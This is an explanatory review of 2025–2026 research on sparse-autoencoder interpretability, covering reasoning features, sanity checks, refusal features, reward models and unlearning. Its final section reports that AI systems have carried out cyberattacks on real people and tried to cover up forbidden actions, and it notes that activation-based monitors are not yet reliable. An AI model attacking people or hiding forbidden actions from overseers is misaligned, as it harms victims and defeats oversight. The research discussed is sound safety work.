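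Suppose that the activations during reasoning combine a cue, such as the word "wait", which always lies along the same direction, with the reasoning itself, which varies from problem to problem and so spreads over many directions. For directions of length 1, minimising the penalised error subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of each component and sets components smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. Let the cue and the reasoning each have a total size of 1, let the reasoning spread evenly over 100 directions, and let $\lambda/2$ be 0.3. The SAE then keeps the cue with a strength of 0.7. It loses nearly all of the reasoning, which has a typical size of only 0.1 in each direction. By Ma and colleagues' bound, less than 0.3% of the reasoning's squared size remains.

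This conclusion depends on the assumption that reasoning is spread across many weak directions. If a model used one strong direction for "I should go back and check", an SAE could retain it as easily as it retains a direction for a word. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylized and also support their conclusion with experiments.

For each model and set of reasoning texts, they picked the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning and ordinary text, as measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation). For each feature, they then took a few of the tokens or short phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted them into 64-token passages of ordinary web text. If a few inserted tokens or phrases can activate a feature in a passage that contains no reasoning, the feature probably isn't detecting reasoning.

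Across the 14 main settings, 45% to 90% of the supposed reasoning features responded to the inserted words alone. These figures include effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and count the best result from several ways of inserting the words. Large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, occurred for 23% to 66% of the features.

Ma and colleagues ran a second test on the features that had not responded. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate a hypothesis about what each feature detected and to write ordinary text designed to activate it. They also used it to paraphrase the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most. They tested 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

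The paraphrases address the question more directly than the inserted words, because they keep the reasoning and remove its usual language. But the search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once it found three failures of each kind, so a detector that is right most of the time could still fail the test. The result shows that each feature has exceptions, but not how common they are in normal use.

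The steering study is small and provides little evidence about the AIRI team's results. Ma and colleagues steered three features in Google's Gemma-3-12B, and accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. They describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations, but the first two drops are severe. Galichin and colleagues had tuned the steering strength on their own model, and the same multiple may have been too strong for Gemma.

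Ma and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, using the AIRI team's own SAE at layer 19. Inserted words activated 77 of the 100 features chosen with mathematical texts and 59 of the 100 chosen with general texts, with large effects for 46 and 25 respectively. None of the 40 other features they examined passed the second test. However, they chose features by Cohen's d rather than ReasonScore, and they don't report how many of the AIRI team's 46 features were among them. Their critique therefore applies to the AIRI team's SAE, but not necessarily to the features that team selected.

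ReasonScore would probably not help a feature pass the word test, since it selects features that are active around ten particular words. A more informative experiment would be to paraphrase the passages that activate the 46 features and check whether a "reflection" feature still activates when the model abandons a step without saying "wait". Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The AAAI paper does not discuss the critique, which first appeared in January 2026, and its authors do not appear to have published a reply.

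Ma and colleagues offer another explanation for why steering can help. Turning up a cue feature makes the model more likely to write "wait", and a model that has just written "wait" tends to check its work. They cite earlier research in which inserting that word where a model was about to stop reasoning raised its competition scores. On this account, the feature does affect the answer, but the checking comes from abilities elsewhere in the model.

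### Later tests in 2026

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tested how well ReasonScore finds features that can make a model adopt a given strategy, such as backtracking or checking an answer by another method. On DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, 33% of the features picked by ReasonScore could do this, compared with 61% of those picked by their own method, which selects features by the words they make more likely in the output. On Qwen3-8B, the figures were 27% and 52%. Fang and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the last layer, where a feature's link to the output words is most direct, which may have favoured their method. Still, most of the ReasonScore features could not produce the strategy, so activity near a word is a poor guide to what a feature can make a model do.

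Fang and colleagues' other results suggest that steering does more than add words. They compared it with directly raising the probability of the keywords. In one example, a model with a boosted "another" wrote that it would check "another value" and continued with the same method, while the steered model tried a different approach. They also added "wait" after wrong answers and had the models continue reasoning. On MATH-500 problems, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B corrected 21% of its errors with the added word alone and 33% when it was also steered. Fang and colleagues selected the steered features by their own method, and a separate program chose the strategy for each problem, so the gain is not evidence about ReasonScore.

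Hesitation may contribute less to accuracy than it seems to. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that removing features that promote hesitation words, along with a related group, cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500, yet accuracy held up on three of four benchmarks. Long reasoning can also indicate a problem. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed one of the most active features in another DeepSeek model, which then produced longer, more repetitive text with more self-monitoring phrases. The extra length that Galichin and colleagues observed is therefore evidence of better reasoning only if accuracy rises with it.

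*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that part of the problem lies in analysing one token at a time, as the AIRI team's SAE does. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. When passages described backtracking without the usual cue words, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", the best passage-level SAE detected 66% of them, while two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. The test used a different model from the one the AIRI team studied, and detecting a change of plan in a text is not the same as finding the process by which a model changes its own plan. But the model tested, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, is a base model, so at least one feature that tracks backtracking across different wordings can exist without a separate stage of reasoning training.

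## Testing the tools, and work on model safety

In February 2026 Tutubalina and five colleagues, four of whom had worked with her on the reasoning study, posted a paper that questions that study's main tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) examines whether the usual tests of an SAE can show that the features it finds are real. The team restricted what the SAEs could learn and checked whether their scores fell. The approach resembles Tutubalina's 2020 work on medical concepts, in which she and two colleagues removed duplicate phrases from the test data and the scores fell.

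### A test with known features

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the team made artificial activations from known features. It drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. It then trained SAEs that matched these numbers, with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time. The team counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with an SAE direction was above 0.8.

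The four designs it tested limit the number of active features in different ways. TopK keeps exactly the 20 strongest features for each input. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per input across a batch, JumpReLU learns a minimum strength for each feature, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one.

When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost no features, and BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. In a second, more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

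An SAE can rebuild activations well without finding the true features, because 3,200 directions overlap heavily in 100 dimensions and many combinations of them give nearly the same result. TopK's 99.9% shows that the data contained enough information to find the right ones.

The figure of 7% to 9% makes the result look worse than it is, because it counts very rare features the same as common ones. Under the distribution the team used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE that finds only these still describes much of that activity. But it would miss rare features, and a safety researcher may care most about something a model rarely does. In the setting where all features are equally common, the missed features can't be discounted as rare.

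The true features in this test were active independently of each other, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated it on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. With 20 active features, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest SAE direction was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

### SAEs with frozen parts

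For real activations, the team compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately restricted ones. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The team built three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps every direction at its random starting value.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights for deciding which inputs activate each feature.
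- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

All other parts of these SAEs were still trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The main experiments used layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features.

The team scored the SAEs on three standard tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini described a feature based on passages that activated it, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 other passages would also activate it. The probing test measured how well the best single feature identified a property of a text, such as its language or topic. The causal editing test copied feature strengths from one word to another to try to change one fact without changing others. For example, copying feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should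 make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

The best restricted SAE scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Each comparison uses the restricted version that scored best on that test, and no single version did well on all the tests. The table gives the BatchTopK results with 160 active features.

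| Test | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing score gives equal weight to whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better. The team also trained each SAE three times and tested the differences for significance across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, so the paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong for the baselines as a group.

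Some of the remaining gaps are too small to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the standard evaluations on one unchanged SAE from the same layer of Gemma. For a difference to be reliable, two scores from single runs had to be at least 0.016 apart on interpretability, or 0.035 on one-feature probing. By that rough guide, the trained SAE's 0.03 lead on interpretability is probably real, but its 0.03 lead on probing could be noise.

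### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

Only the soft-frozen decoder performed about as well as the trained SAE on causal editing, and it came close on interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the decoder's directions being able to reach a given true feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. They infer that the decoder does well by combining nearly random directions.

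But a direction can move towards a true feature without reaching it. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a lot of learning. The team's experiment with tighter limits helps show how much this matters. In the table below, the second column follows from geometry and the scores are the team's.

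| Minimum cosine with the random start | Largest possible cosine with an unrelated direction | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (fully frozen) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Editing scores varied by about 0.03 to 0.05 between training runs, so the small declines from 0.73 to 0.68 mean little. The larger drop, to 0.56, occurs when training can't change the directions at all. Most of the editing success therefore seems to depend on the small part of each direction that training can still change in the soft-frozen decoder, which makes that decoder a poor substitute for a random one.

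In probing, the fully frozen decoder did as well as the soft-frozen ones, so that pattern does not appear. This supports the team's explanation that, among tens of thousands of features, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

### Revision and responses

The team has narrowed the conclusion of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In the first abstract, they reported that SAEs recover only 9% of true features and concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, they limit the failure to three of the four designs and conclude that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They now call the findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The experiments support this version much better than the first.

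One argument in the revised paper is still too strong. Frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained version on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success with artificial data came from the simplified setup. But if the metrics can't measure whether an SAE has recovered true features, they can't show that TopK failed to recover them in Gemma.

No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared. The closest is a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which accepts that high scores are weak evidence about learned directions but adds two qualifications. First, the frozen SAEs still learn through their other parts. Second, the editing scores of both trained and frozen SAEs are near 0.5 in the deeper Gemma layer and in Llama, so only layer 12 of Gemma is informative for that test. The survey also cites an earlier experiment by Makelov and colleagues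 that distinguishes the two kinds of SAE. In it, SAEs with frozen decoders did markedly worse than trained ones at controlling how GPT-2 completes sentences about two people.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, also tested SAEs, using models that process images. Li trained pairs of SAEs from different random starts, removed a feature found by one from the model's activations, and separately removed the closest match found by the other. The two removals changed the model's output in nearly the same way for 12% to 70% of matched feature pairs, depending on the model and layer. When the second SAE had frozen random directions, the figure was zero, which was predictable because a random direction is hardly ever close to a learned one. Li did not include a soft-frozen decoder among the controls. The 12% to 70% range is more informative because it shows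 that many features depend on the random start of the SAE that found them.

Other work supports the complaint about metrics. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, from ICLR 2026, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs got similar interpretability scores whether the language model was trained or had random weights. Chanin found that probing with up to 16 features was over 99% accurate for almost every SAE trained on artificial data, although the SAEs' average cosine similarity with the true features was only 0.56 to 0.79.

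### What this means for the reasoning features

The reasoning study relied partly on good reconstruction and features with readable meanings, two kinds of evidence that the sanity checks call into question. Restricted SAEs can have both, so neither shows that the model itself uses these features as units. Chance matches are also a problem, because the team used ReasonScore to pick its candidates from tens of thousands of features.

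The steering results are less affected. If adding a direction makes a model reason for longer or solve more problems, it does so regardless of how the direction was found. It is still unclear whether the SAE had to learn anything to find it. Researchers could settle this by using ReasonScore to select features from a frozen SAE and steering them in the same way, but Korznikov and colleagues ran their baselines on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, not on the reasoning model.

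The comparison between the base model and the reasoning model also still holds in part. New SAEs trained on the reasoning model and reasoning text contained close matches for over half of the chosen features. If those SAEs were initialized with different random values from the original, directions that stayed near their initial values would almost never have matched so closely. Ma and colleagues object that such features follow the vocabulary of reasoning, and that objection would remain even if the SAE beat every baseline.

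### Refusal, reward models and unlearning

Tutubalina's joint work on model safety and reliability includes *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), by the same six people as the sanity checks. The paper examines what changes inside a model when developers fine-tune it into a chat assistant. SAEs trained on a base model reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as the base model's own, although individual features became active on different inputs. The team concluded that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones. They used refusal as a test case and identified base-model features that had shifted to respond to harmful instructions. Intervening on these features confirmed that they help cause the chat model's refusals.

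The reasoning study found nearly the opposite, with most of the features appearing only after reasoning training. Both findings could be true, since learning to refuse may require less change than learning to reason at length. But similar reconstruction is weak evidence that no new concepts have appeared, because the sanity checks show that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well with the wrong directions. The refusal experiment is stronger evidence because it tests the model's behaviour. If the result holds more widely, developers could watch known features for changes after each round of training, which is easier than searching for new ones.

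In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. At every step, they generated five continuations and kept the one with the highest score. This raised the accuracy of standard mathematical models, by more than 70% in relative terms for some, but did not help three reasoning models, whose accuracy fell by up to 14%.

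To find out why, the team trained linear predictors to estimate the reward from the reward model's activations at each layer. For standard models, the early layers held almost no information about the reward. For reasoning models, the predictors explained over 60% of its variation at the second layer, before a network has usually processed much of the text's meaning. The team then trained SAEs and found 50 features that were consistently more active on text from reasoning models. Of these, 40 responded to formatting such as spaces, punctuation and unusual characters, and 10 to mathematical content or the structure of a mathematical discussion.

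The early predictability is better evidence than the 80% figure that the reward model scores reasoning text by its surface, because it involves the reward itself. For the 80% figure, Dontsov and colleagues selected features that distinguish two sources of text, and formatting is an obvious difference between them whether or not it affects the score. Removing the 40 features and scoring the same steps again would be a more direct test. The lost accuracy may also have another explanation. Reasoning models often try an approach, drop it and correct themselves, so choosing the highest-scoring step each time could interrupt a useful search even if the scores were sound. The team notes that it examined only one reward model and that its feature labels are partly subjective.

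CLEAR, by Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), is a benchmark for machine unlearning, which means removing particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A company might need this if its model had learned private details about someone. Most earlier tests covered either text or images, but removing a person's biography from a model that handles both may leave it able to recognise their face. CLEAR contains 200 fictitious people and 3,700 images with matching questions and answers. Because the people are invented, researchers can control what a model learns about them and check what remains. The team compared 11 methods and found that unlearning text and images together worked better than unlearning either alone. Real personal data may be harder to remove, since it may have appeared many times in different forms in a model's original training data.

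Tutubalina also co-authored a 2025 paper on attacks against small language models that developers have trained to behave safely.

### Changing priorities in interpretability

Interpretability teams at the large AI companies have meanwhile moved towards practical safety problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving such problems directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed a year later. Its team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

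One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a developer who reads only the written steps may miss a problem. This makes inspecting the activations more urgent. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. The refusal and reward-model studies resemble this work because they start from a specific behaviour and look for its cause, though the models are much smaller.

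Tools in practical use still need to be compared with baselines. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's activations into text, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A readable description doesn't prove that such a tool works, since GPT-4o-mini also wrote usable descriptions for features whose directions had stayed close to random.
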